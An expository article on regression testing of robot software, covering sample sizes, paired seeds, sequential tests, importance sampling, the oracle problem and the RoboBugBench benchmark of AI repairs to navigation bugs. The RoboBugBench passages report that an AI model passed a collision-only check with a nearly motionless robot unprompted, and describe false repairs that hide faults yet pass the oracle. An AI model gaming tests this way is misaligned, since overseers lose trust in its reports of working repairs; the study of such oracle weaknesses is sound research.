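The factor 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level for a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. Each term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result.

Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The term in brackets is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the team needs about 1,140 runs of each version. Over those runs, the old version would fail about 23 times and the new one about 46. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an increase from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800 runs of each.

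Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, at 5 per cent significance and 90 per cent power. A suite of 50 scenarios then needs 5,000 runs for every check. The 100-run estimate is about right for a drop from 90 to 80 per cent if the team already knows the old version's pass rate. If the team has to estimate that rate too, it needs more than 200 runs of each version per scenario.

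A test with too few runs will nearly always report no significant regression. Ten runs of each version would almost never reveal a rise in failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent, so a team that releases whenever the test finds nothing would release the worse version. Bhardwaj's tool can therefore return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. A team can also release an update only when the data rule out a loss bigger than a margin it has chosen, so that too few runs delay the release instead of letting a regression through.

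### Many comparisons at once

The 5 per cent risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison. If a team tests 1,000 unchanged scenarios separately at that level, it can expect around 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. Each scenario then gets a level of 0.005 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite below 5 per cent. The stricter level raises the factor 7.85 in the formula to about 24, so detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes more runs, roughly 3,500 of each version in every scenario.

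Adding up the failures across the whole suite takes far fewer runs, since the team makes only one comparison. The total can reveal a general decline, but it hides a severe decline in a single scenario. If a scenario that used to pass 99 per cent of the time now always fails, the expected total rises only from about ten failures to eleven. A team might therefore test separately only the scenarios that matter on their own, such as a child running into the road, and pool the rest.

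A similar problem arises when a team compares several versions with each other. Seven versions make 21 pairs and twenty make 190. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed to compare learned robot policies. Each pair starts with a share of the permitted risk of error. Once the trials have settled one pair, its share passes to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. The method also chooses the next policy to test by which comparisons look easiest to settle. The team has to fix the shares and the rules for passing them on before collecting any data.

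Badithela and colleagues tested AnyRank on more than 7,000 recorded runs of over 20 policies. In a comparison of four policies, it took about half as many physical trials as a sequential Bonferroni procedure. The saving was less consistent on synthetic data. With up to 5,000 trials allowed per policy, ranking ten policies took 3,259 trials with AnyRank and 5,191 with Bonferroni, while ranking five took 1,554 and 1,683. The researchers also tested the method behind an existing robot leaderboard, which ordered some policies differently after 2,450 trials than after 5,106. That method always produces a complete ranking, whereas AnyRank reports a tie when the trials cannot separate two policies.

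### Failures too rare to see

Some failures have to be so rare that a team hopes to see none in testing. If a robot fails at rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs a tester can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 250 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds per run.

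A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs around 47,000 runs to support the same claim. Even a robot ten times safer than claimed, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 runs, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, the failure rate is constant, and scenarios come up as often in testing as in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a software update can break the constant-rate assumption. Strictly speaking, every update therefore resets the count of clean runs to zero, unless the team can argue that some of the old evidence still applies.

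*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the road testing that such calculations require for driver assistance and automated driving. It finds that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests. The methods below are more useful for comparing two versions, because the tester only has to estimate the difference between them.

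### The same random numbers for both versions

Some of the difference between two sets of runs is luck. Perhaps the old version met an empty street and the new one met a pedestrian who stepped out. In a simulator, a tester can remove some of this luck by giving both versions the same random seeds, so that run 17 has the same pedestrian each time. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. For *M* pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

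(1/*M*) × [Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new)]

The covariance is zero for independent runs and positive if the two versions tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. In the earlier example of a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, suppose the new version fails on every seed where the old one failed and on an equal number of others. Fewer than 400 pairs are then enough to detect the rise, compared with 1,140 independent runs of each version.

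*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the benefit of pairing in an economic simulator. It compared a government policy with and without a basic income, using 22 seeds for each. The correlation between paired results was mostly above 0.9. With pairing, the 95 per cent interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, a clear reduction. Analysing the same number of runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma adds that pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero, and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

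The correlation weakens as the two versions' trajectories diverge. One reason is that an extra random draw in one version shifts the numbers used by later draws. Giving each component its own generator limits this shift, but Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that numbers can still shift within a component. They suggest calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "pedestrian 12 decides whether to cross at second 4". The pedestrian then gets the same number whatever the program did earlier.

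Buffalo and colleagues, who work on epidemic models, give the example of a placebo vaccine that has no effect but makes the program draw extra random numbers. Robot testers could run a similar check by making a dummy update that only draws a few unused random numbers, then seeing whether the paired runs still match. If they don't, using the same seeds is not enough to keep the runs matched.

Even when both runs use the same random numbers, the same event can have different consequences. A pedestrian may step out at second 4 in both runs, when the old version has already passed but the new one is still approaching. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a study of software agents, splits the variance of a result into a part explained by shared environmental noise and a remainder. Pairing cancels only the first part. *DC-Ada* (2026) describes the same limit for robots. It uses common random numbers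 to decide whether to accept small changes to robot controllers, and pairing reduces both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as long as the trajectories stay similar.

Paired seeds should therefore work best for small updates and short scenarios. They will help less with a retrained planner that drives differently from the first second, or in a simulator where most of the variation comes from message timing, which seeds don't control. Physical trials have no seed, although a tester can put the cup in the same place for both versions. Physical trials can also be paired with simulated ones, but *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that the results may correlate poorly even when both trials start from the same position. Its method therefore averages 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting points within a two-centimetre square.

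### Stopping early

A tester who checks an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stops as soon as it shows a difference, will raise too many false alarms, because every check is another chance to be misled by luck. This is a problem for testers who want to save trials by stopping early, for example when the new version has failed the first eight of 50. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the increase in false alarms with simulated data. When they applied a standard test repeatedly as results came in, its false-alarm rate went above the 5 per cent limit.

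Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes one called N-SCORE. For a regression test, the tester keeps a running number that starts at 1 and, after each pair of runs, one of the old version and one of the new, multiplies it by 1 + *ξ* × (old score − new score), where *ξ* is between 0 and 1.

If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and *ξ* is 0.5, the number grows by half whenever only the new version fails, halves whenever only the old version fails, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the number does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair and declare a regression as soon as the number reaches 20. Eight disagreements in a row in which only the new version fails are enough, since 1.5⁸ is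 about 25.6. The actual method adjusts *ξ* as testing proceeds to reach a decision sooner.

The 2025 study introduced another sequential test, STEP, for pass-or-fail results with a maximum number of trials set in advance. In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel using a policy from early in training and one from much later. Over 50 trials each, the early policy succeeded 56 per cent of the time and the later one 92 per cent. STEP and two older sequential tests all detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the test and the maximum, so more than half the trials were unnecessary for this comparison.

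The same study had less success telling closely matched policies apart. It compared two published robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a toy carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76 of 100, and none of the statistical tests could establish which was better. If those were the true success rates, reliably identifying the better model would take around 500 trials of each. Robot researchers typically run between 10 and 60. An update that lowered a robot arm's success rate by eight percentage points would therefore often go unnoticed in physical testing.

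Sequential tests assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a team tests the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a change in the light or a worn gripper may look like a regression. Alternating between the versions spreads such changes over both.

### Scores instead of pass or fail

A car that passes a cyclist with two metres to spare and one that misses her by a few centimetres may both pass a test. A continuous margin records the difference by measuring how comfortably each run met the requirement. Suppose the old version leaves 1.0 metre on average and the new one 0.9, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and anything under 0.5 metres counts as a failure. The failure rate has then risen from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent. Detecting that rise from passes and failures takes about 800 runs of each version, while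 detecting the fall in the average margin takes about 63.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues measured this saving on real robots, using data from an earlier study of ten manipulation tasks, five in simulation and five on hardware. For each task, they compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained on that task alone. The partial-credit score counted the stages of the task the robot completed.

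| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Hardware tasks decided | – | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

For example, when the robot had to cut an apple, STEP reached no decision after 50 trials of each policy, while N-SCORE reached one after 29. Most of the gain over STEP seems to come from giving partial credit, because an older sequential method that also did so needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware, about the same as N-SCORE.

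N-SCORE requires scores with a known minimum and maximum, and it compares averages, which can improve while the robot becomes more dangerous. If the old version always leaves a cyclist 1.0 metre of clearance, and the new one leaves 1.4 metres in 98 runs out of 100 but hits her in the other two, the average clearance rises to 1.37 metres. Margins are useful for detecting a gradual loss of safety, but a team still has to count collisions separately.

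### Sampling dangerous cases more often

A tester learns very little about rare failures from most ordinary driving. With importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for this by weighting the results. Each result's weight is the real probability of its situation divided by the probability with which the tester picked it.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply in 1 run in 1,000, and that the robot crashes in 10 per cent of those runs and never otherwise, so it crashes in 1 run in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs the tester would probably see no crashes. If the tester picks cut-ins half the time instead, 1,000 runs contain about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by the ordinary frequency of cut-ins divided by their frequency in the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000,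 which is the correct 1 in 10,000. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary runs would take about 500,000 runs.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies this idea to simulated traffic. Its method finds the most dangerous nearby vehicle, makes it drive more aggressively, and weights the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two related search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. In the test scenario, a vehicle merged into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position.

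Estimating how often failures happen requires knowing how common each situation is on the road, so finding more failures is not enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such faults would improve safety very little.

Importance sampling also assumes that every situation in which the robot could fail has some chance of being selected. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a learned model to choose risky scenarios for training robots, but pick a small share of scenarios without regard to risk. They warn that some weights can still become very large.

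This is especially a problem in regression testing, because the tester usually knows where the old version was weak, but an update can create a weakness somewhere else. Suppose the update in the cut-in example also introduces a fault that causes a crash in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary situations, which doubles the overall crash rate. The chance that the 500 ordinary runs reveal the fault is only about 5 per cent. If one of those runs did crash, it would have a weight of about 2 and count as much as 1,000 crashes in cut-ins.

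## Deciding whether a robot behaved correctly

Calculations about the number of runs start from a count of passes and failures, so somebody or something must first decide which runs failed. Testers call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour the oracle problem, an oracle being a means of making that decision. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but is too difficult to use in practice. Running such a program more times doesn't help testers tell whether its results are right.

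Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), allow an oracle to give no verdict on some tests, or to give a probability instead. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an unsound oracle misses failures and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

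Barr and colleagues sort test oracles by where their information comes from. Specified oracles come from a formal statement of what the system should do, and derived oracles from other material, such as documentation or recordings of earlier runs. Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge, for example that programs should not crash. If none of these is available, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and found that 317 concerned specified oracles, although they note that practitioners seldom write specifications.

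### Why robots make the problem worse

It can be hard to decide whether a robot behaved correctly. Suppose a delivery van has stopped and blocks the lane of a narrow street. A solid line, which drivers normally must not cross, separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The test car waits behind the van for eight seconds, crosses the line, passes the van with 1.1 metres to spare and returns to its lane.

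Suppose a van has stopped in front of an autonomous car on a road with a solid center line. The car is probably required to stay on its side of the line and to take its passengers to their destination without holding up traffic, and it can't do both while the van is there. Some traffic laws let a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Such a law settles the conflict where it applies, but the tester still has to decide whether the van counted as stationary, because a van waiting at a red light isn't moving and the car shouldn't overtake it.

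Even if crossing the line was right, the car could have left a gap of 0.9 metres or 1.4, and waited five seconds or fifteen. Crossing after one second seems reckless and waiting ten minutes seems useless, but no exact waiting time separates good behaviour from bad. Chur and colleagues point out that, for robots in general, several responses to a situation can be correct, and the boundaries between correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour are blurred.

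Testers therefore use substitutes for a full oracle, each of which can judge some aspects of the behaviour and not others.

### Crashes and collisions

The easiest substitute for a written specification is to check that the software has not crashed and the robot has not hit anything. These checks work in any scenario. Fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of random inputs, depends on such checks because random inputs don't come with expected outputs.

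*ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) collected 221 bugs from seven software systems built on ROS. Forty-two of the bugs made part of a robot's functionality unavailable, and in 20 of these the software crashed. Another 44 made a robot behave incorrectly. In most of these cases, the software kept running but computed the wrong thing. One bug caused a small wheeled robot to do wheelies whenever it set off from a standstill. Another made the same type of robot turn the wrong way when it reversed slowly.

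A robot that never moves will pass a test that checks only for collisions. Tuzikov found this problem in an early version of RoboBugBench, a benchmark for repairs to robot software, where avoiding collisions was the only criterion for 10 of the first 15 bugs. Tuzikov predicted that a patch could pass without repairing the bug, and then tested this. One such patch passed even though the robot moved only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. An AI model later used the same strategy without being prompted to.

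Collision checks raise false alarms. They flag a test car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light, though it did nothing wrong. They also miss failures, such as a car that waits all afternoon behind a parked van.

### Written rules

In property-based testing, testers write rules that the robot must obey in every situation, so they don't also have to work out the expected outcome of each test. For the restaurant robot of Chur and colleagues, one rule is that its speed must never exceed 0.8 metres per second. Another is that after a message announcing the start of a delivery, a later message must report that the delivery was completed or failed.

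The tool HAROS can turn rules like these into tests for ROS software. It analyzes the source code to find which nodes exchange which messages, then sends generated messages with varying content, order and timing, and checks for violations. Chur and colleagues also describe a team that tested an agricultural robot in randomly generated virtual crop fields and checked the same properties in all of them, so one rule can cover thousands of tests.

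The delivery rule sets no deadline, so a robot that is still on its way to the table hasn't broken it, and no test of finite length can show a violation. Adding "within five minutes" fixes this, but someone then has to justify that limit. Distance limits need justifying too. One of the example tests requires the robot to stop within 0.3 metres of the table, which seems fine for handing over a plate but would be far too lax for docking with a charger.

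Exceptions to a rule add more thresholds to set. For the van, the tester might write that the car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. For a program to check this rule, the tester must specify how many seconds a vehicle must be still to count as stationary, how to recognise a queue, and how far ahead the road must be empty, and each of these choices will be wrong on some street.

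Checking these rules also requires trustworthy measurements. A simulator provides the exact position of every pedestrian, but on a real road the distances may come from the robot's own perception software. If that software misses a pedestrian, the robot can drive straight at her without breaking a rule about keeping its distance from detected pedestrians.

### Robustness margins

A rule with a number in it also gives a continuous margin, like the clearance left for a cyclist. Suppose that a car in the oncoming lane must always stay at least 20 metres from oncoming traffic, and let *d*(*t*) be its distance from the nearest oncoming car at time *t*. The robustness margin *ρ* is the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − 20 over the part of the run that the car spends in that lane:

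*ρ* = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 20)

A positive margin means the car kept the rule with that many metres to spare, and a negative margin means it broke the rule by that many metres.

The old version of the software overtakes the van and returns to its lane when the oncoming car is 24.1 metres away, 4.1 metres more than the required 20. The new version returns when the oncoming car is 20.3 metres away, a margin of 0.3 metres, so both versions pass the test. If each car is driving at 10 metres per second, the gap closes at 20 metres per second, and the new version returns to its lane about 0.19 seconds later than the old one.

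Whether this is a regression depends partly on how much the margin varies between runs. If 4.1 and 0.3 metres are the averages and the standard deviation is half a metre, the old version will practically never break the rule, while the new version will break it in about 27 per cent of runs. That drop in the pass rate is a regression, even though the run above passed. If the standard deviation is only five centimetres, the new version will practically always pass too.

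In that case the answer depends on why the team chose 20 metres. If that figure already includes a generous safety margin, the new version has given up extra distance that nobody needed, perhaps in exchange for a gentler return to the lane. If it was a rough guess at where danger begins, losing 3.8 metres matters. The 4.1 metres was never a requirement, so the rule alone can't settle the question. A team can avoid arguing about each case by deciding beforehand how much margin an update may lose, just as it decides how large a drop in the pass rate to tolerate.

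Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time. If a rule says something must always hold, its margin is the smallest one during the run, and if it says something must happen at some point, its margin is the largest. If two rules must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two, and if either is enough, it is the larger. Tuzikov cites tools, such as Breach and S-TaLiRo, that try to find runs that break a rule by searching for inputs with the smallest possible margin.

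Combining rules this way can hide a regression. Suppose the team also requires the car to stay behind the solid line, and both versions cross it by 0.8 metres to get past the van. The combined margin is the smaller of −0.8 and 4.1 for the old version, and the smaller of −0.8 and 0.3 for the new one. Both come to −0.8, so the combined margin doesn't show the 3.8-metre loss. The combination also treats a metre of distance and a metre per second of speed as equally important unless somebody rescales them. It therefore seems better to keep a separate margin for each rule.

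### Relations between two runs

A tester who doesn't know the right output for any single input may still know how two outputs should be related. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e^x. Few people know the value of e^0.3, but e^0.3 × e^−0.3 must equal 1, so the tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1. This rule is a metamorphic relation, which states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

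The tester could change the van's colour from white to blue and run the scenario again. The car should do roughly the same thing. If it waits behind the white van but pulls out in front of oncoming traffic to pass the blue one, the tester has found a software fault without having to decide how long the car should wait. This test would not catch a car that passes both vans equally dangerously.

Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tried the approach on simulated drones. In one test, two drones flew along separate, unobstructed 100-metre paths and then back. The relation required each drone's two flights to match within one metre in distance and three seconds in time, and neither drone to take evasive action.

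The relation failed only once, when a drone took a few seconds to recognise that it had reached a waypoint and its two flights differed by about seven seconds. The cause seemed to be overload, so Adigun and colleagues raised the time tolerance to ten seconds and saw no further failures. This removed the false alarm, but an update that made a drone hesitate for seven seconds on one flight would now pass too. An update that slowed both flights equally would have passed even with the old tolerance.

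In another test, an obstacle stood between the two points, and the relation required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction. This relation applies to each flight separately, because the result of one flight does not constrain the other. A drone that swerves and then hits the obstacle would satisfy it.

A robot's runs differ even when the input stays the same, so metamorphic relations that demand exactly equal outputs will constantly raise false alarms. Barr and colleagues describe statistical metamorphic testing, which checks a relation using statistics over the outputs, but the tester must again decide how many runs are enough. Barr and colleagues see automating the discovery of relations as the biggest challenge, because people mostly have to work them out by hand.

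### Learned models of normal behaviour

A tool can also work out the rules automatically. Daikon, a tool for ordinary software, starts with candidate rules, such as "x is never negative", runs the program on its tests, and deletes every candidate that a run violates. The remaining rules describe how the program has behaved so far, and a tester can check whether the next version still obeys them.

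If someone did this for the restaurant robot with recordings of 500 deliveries, the surviving rules might include the speed limit of 0.8 metres per second and a rule that the robot never turns left out of the kitchen, because no customer in the recordings sat on that side. Barr and colleagues report that such tools often infer incorrect or irrelevant rules, and they cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

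Mithra, a tool for systems that combine software with physical machinery, learns an oracle without needing the right answer for each run, and treats anomalies as signs of failure. This could catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. A learned model would probably have flagged the wheeled robot's wheelies if the recordings had included its tilt.

But unusual behaviour can be correct. If the car never crossed a solid line in the recordings, the model will flag the first justified crossing. It will also accept careless crossings as normal if the recordings contain many of them. A model trained on the old version's runs therefore learns to treat that version's mistakes as normal. Comparing the two versions directly has the same weakness.

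### Human judgement

A person watching the video can see that the van has its hazard lights on and its back doors open, and that the driver of the oncoming car has stopped to wave the test car through. None of the rules above accounts for these details. People also notice problems they weren't looking for.

People do not have time to watch every run. Watching 5,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours, and a team would need to do that for every update. A viewer would also be unlikely to notice that one version returned to its lane 0.19 seconds later than the other after passing the van, and two people may well disagree about whether eight seconds was long enough to wait. It makes more sense to apply rules and margins to every run and show people only the runs that break a rule or come close, though they will then never see a failure that no rule covers.

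### How few tests robots have

In *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues drew on interviews with ten robotics practitioners and identified nine challenges. One was the lack of an oracle, a way to decide whether the robot behaved correctly. They ask, for example, whether a robot that stops five centimetres from its destination has failed. One interviewee found it hard to tell bad behaviour from behaviour that was strange but correct.

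Even where a right answer exists, measuring it can cost too much. One developer had to test a camera that measured how two vehicles moved relative to each other, and the equipment for an independent measurement to compare with was extremely expensive. A manager at another company believed it was cheaper to pay an intern to test the robot by hand than to build a computer-vision system to judge it automatically. The oracle problem is not the only reason for the shortage of automated tests. The interviewees also blamed pressure from customers to deliver quickly and colleagues who saw little value in tests.

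Timperley and colleagues measured this shortage in their collection of bugs. The collection includes 156 bugs that developers had fixed and that caused failures when the software started or while it was running. Only 15 of those fixes, fewer than 10 per cent, came with a test. The team counted a fix as having a test if it added or changed a file with "test" in its name or folder, and then checked the remaining fixes by hand. They did not check whether each of the 15 tests would reveal the bug, so even fewer may be useful. The bugs date from 2010 to 2018, and the team chose the seven systems partly because they were familiar with them, so the figure can't represent all robot software.

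Tuzikov found something similar in more recent software. Among the bugs with a published fix from the original developers, Tuzikov found only one with a test, and that test passed on both the faulty and repaired versions.

Timperley and colleagues report that 115 of their 221 bugs had effects that someone could observe from outside the robot. They say that detecting these bugs relied heavily on people, because it is so hard to specify how a whole robot should behave. But they also point out that users and developers had reported every bug against a particular software component, so a regression test for that component might be possible. For example, it's hard to write an oracle for good driving, but the robot that turned the wrong way in reverse did so because of an error in a calculation, and a test can check whether the result of a calculation is correct.

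The 2026 review by Chur and colleagues covers published research on robot testing, whereas Afzal and colleagues asked practitioners. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether practice has changed. The review still lists the oracle problem as an open challenge. Researchers mostly deal with it through scenarios, properties and models of the expected behaviour, but Chur and colleagues warn that developing such a model is a complex task. The review also found 47 papers on techniques that judge software from the outside, two on techniques that use its internal structure, and three on unit tests, which check small pieces of code. Most of the research therefore concerns whole robots, for which the oracle problem is hardest.

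### RoboBugBench: testing the oracle itself

RoboBugBench, published in October 2026, measures how well AI models repair robot software. The bugs came with almost no usable tests, so Tuzikov had to build an oracle, and then tried to make it give wrong verdicts.

The benchmark contains 33 real bugs in Nav2, a navigation system for ROS 2. Each bug comes with a mission in the Gazebo simulator that triggers the fault, a control mission that uses the same code legitimately, and a known correct repair. To grade a proposed repair, the benchmark compiles it into Nav2, runs the simulated robot through the missions, and checks criteria such as distance to the goal, collisions, speed, and whether the software is still running. A repair must meet the criteria that the buggy version fails and continue to meet those it already passes. The criteria it already passes prevent a motionless robot from passing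 the test.

Tuzikov accepted a bug only if repeated simulations distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one, and recorded 1,501 valid runs to check this. Five of the 38 candidate bugs were excluded, some because the apparent difference came from mission timing rather than the bug.

The AI models Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 each had one attempt at repairing every bug. The oracle accepted 8, 10 and 12 of their repairs, respectively, and the acceptance rate depended strongly on what the oracle was checking.

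| Main check | Attempted repairs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software stayed alive | 18 | 12 (66.7%) |
| What the robot did | 81 | 18 (22.2%) |

The models tended to succeed or fail on the same bugs, so the 99 attempts are not independent. Counting bugs instead of attempts shows that the oracle accepted at least one repair for all six survival bugs and for eight of the 27 others, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0027).

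Tuzikov attributes the difference to the type of oracle, not to the models' unfamiliarity with robot software. Any patch that removes a crash passes a survival check, but a behavioural check is harder to pass. Another possibility is that bugs that cause crashes are easier to repair. Grading all the bugs on survival alone would help distinguish the two explanations, but Tuzikov has not done this.

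Tuzikov then wrote false repairs for all 11 bugs in the collection at that time. Each one hid the failure without fixing the fault, for example by ignoring a setting that caused trouble or by guarding against only the value used in the test. The oracle accepted all 11, and all 162 individual checks passed. It also accepted five genuine repairs that differed from the known ones. From the genuine repairs alone, Tuzikov might have thought the oracle worked well.

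The oracle accepted false repairs partly because it checked each run separately against a tolerance band based on runs with the correct repair. If the correctly repaired robot stops anywhere between 10 and 30 centimetres from its goal, and a falsely repaired one always stops between 27 and 30, every run with the false repair falls inside the band, even though the two groups of runs clearly differ. Tuzikov therefore reanalysed the same recordings with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the results of both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The new rule rejects a repair if any measurement differs significantly after a correction for testing several measurements.

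| Decision rule | False repairs rejected | Genuine repairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance band for each run | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Comparing distributions, 0.1% significance | 1 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Comparing distributions, 1% significance | 4 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Comparing distributions, 5% significance | 7 of 11 | 1 of 5 |

At the 1 per cent level, the new rule caught four false repairs without rejecting any of the five genuine ones, and it needed no extra simulation. Five is a very small sample, however, and a rule that wrongly rejected 45 per cent of genuine repairs would still have a 5 per cent chance of accepting all five. The rule may also reject a repair that makes the robot drive differently but just as well, because it tests for any difference from the reference runs.

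### What the recordings leave out

No decision rule in the table caught all 11 false repairs, and Tuzikov argues that some would pass any rule. The benchmark records only part of the state of the robot and its software. If a false repair and a genuine one produce the same recordings, every rule based on those recordings must give both the same verdict. Stricter thresholds can't distinguish the two repairs, and neither can robustness margins, which the program calculates from the same recordings.

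One of the bugs was in the software that estimates the robot's position. The software keeps many guesses about where the robot is, and a setting determines how often it draws a new set. Changing this setting to zero while the robot was running made the program divide by zero. The genuine repair replaces the zero with a valid value. The false repair accepts the new value, issues the same kind of warning and reports success, but stores the value in a variable that the program never reads. This prevents the crash, but the setting can no longer be changed. In the control mission, the robot was set to draw new guesses at every fourth update but drew them at every update, and it drove no differently.

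The argument is sound for any given set of recordings, but it doesn't show that all the missed false repairs were undetectable. Moving from the 1 to the 5 per cent level caught three more, so at least some of the recordings did contain a difference. A mission in which the robot had trouble locating itself might also have exposed the ignored setting, because the number of updates between draws could then have affected its path.

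Recordings can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A change to the benchmark cut off the measurements, and for about a day every run recorded only zeros while the robot drove normally. Two verification checks still passed because they relied only on log messages. The benchmark now checks that the measurements vary before it checks their values.

RoboBugBench covers one navigation system, entirely in simulation, and more than half of its bugs involve settings that change while the software is running. An oracle could accept a quite different share of false repairs for a robot arm or a car, or if somebody else wrote the false repairs. The person who wrote the 11 false repairs knew the bugs and the criteria, but the AI models did not, so we cannot infer from this result how many of the 30 accepted repairs were false.

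Tuzikov proposes recording more of what happens inside the software, such as the planner's internal state and the controller's commands. For the ignored setting, a short test of that component would be enough if it set the value to four and checked that the program uses four. This works because someone knows what the variable should contain. Checking internal values would not help much with a neural network that plans the car's path past the van, because nobody knows what those values should be.

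## Comparing a new version with the old one

Regression testing seems to avoid the oracle problem. A tester only needs to know whether the robot still does what it did before the update, so the old version can supply the expected output and nobody has to define good driving. Differential testing applies this idea by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs.

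### The old version as the expected answer

The method is popular in ordinary software. Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019), in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 Google engineers from 110 teams. About 70 per cent compared new code with a version they knew to be good, usually the one customers were using. About 21 per cent reused that version's stored outputs instead of running it again. One engineer said the team's data were too varied for anyone to write down the correct results, so comparing versions was almost the only way to test widely.

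If the new version's output differs from the old version's, the update has broken something, provided that the old output was right, the old version would give it again if rerun, the update was not supposed to change it, and the new version received the same inputs. These conditions all hold for a function that averages numbers, but each can fail for a robot.

The old version may have been wrong. If both versions pass cyclists too closely, the comparison finds no difference. A fault that was already there is not a regression, so this is acceptable for regression testing, but finding no difference does not show that the robot is safe. If only the old version passed too closely, the comparison flags the fix as a possible regression.

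The old version might also have behaved differently on another run. In the earlier example of the car behind a parked van, a ten-millisecond delay in one message determined whether the car waited or pulled out. If the team saved a run in which the old version waited, a new version that pulls out will look different, even if both versions pull out equally often. Software that doesn't control a machine has this problem too. One team told Gulzar and colleagues that when it compared a program with itself, the test reported a significant regression. Comparing the old version with itself is an easy way to find out how large a difference must be to suggest a real change.

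An update may also be meant to change the robot's behaviour. A programmer who renames a variable expects identical output, but one who retrains a pedestrian detector hopes the car will brake earlier. Several of the Google engineers said it was hard to tell good differences from bad ones. They also complained that when a change affects every output, the expected differences can hide one that a bug caused. A retrained planner is an extreme case, because it will probably move every path by at least a few centimetres.

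Finally, the new version may not receive the same inputs as the old one. A tester can resend yesterday's requests to a new version of a web service. But a robot's actions change what its sensors pick up next, so whether the inputs stay the same depends on how the tester uses the recorded sensor data.

### Replaying a recording in open loop

A robot's log records the sensor data, messages between modules and motor commands from a drive. In log replay, a tester feeds this recording to a new software version.

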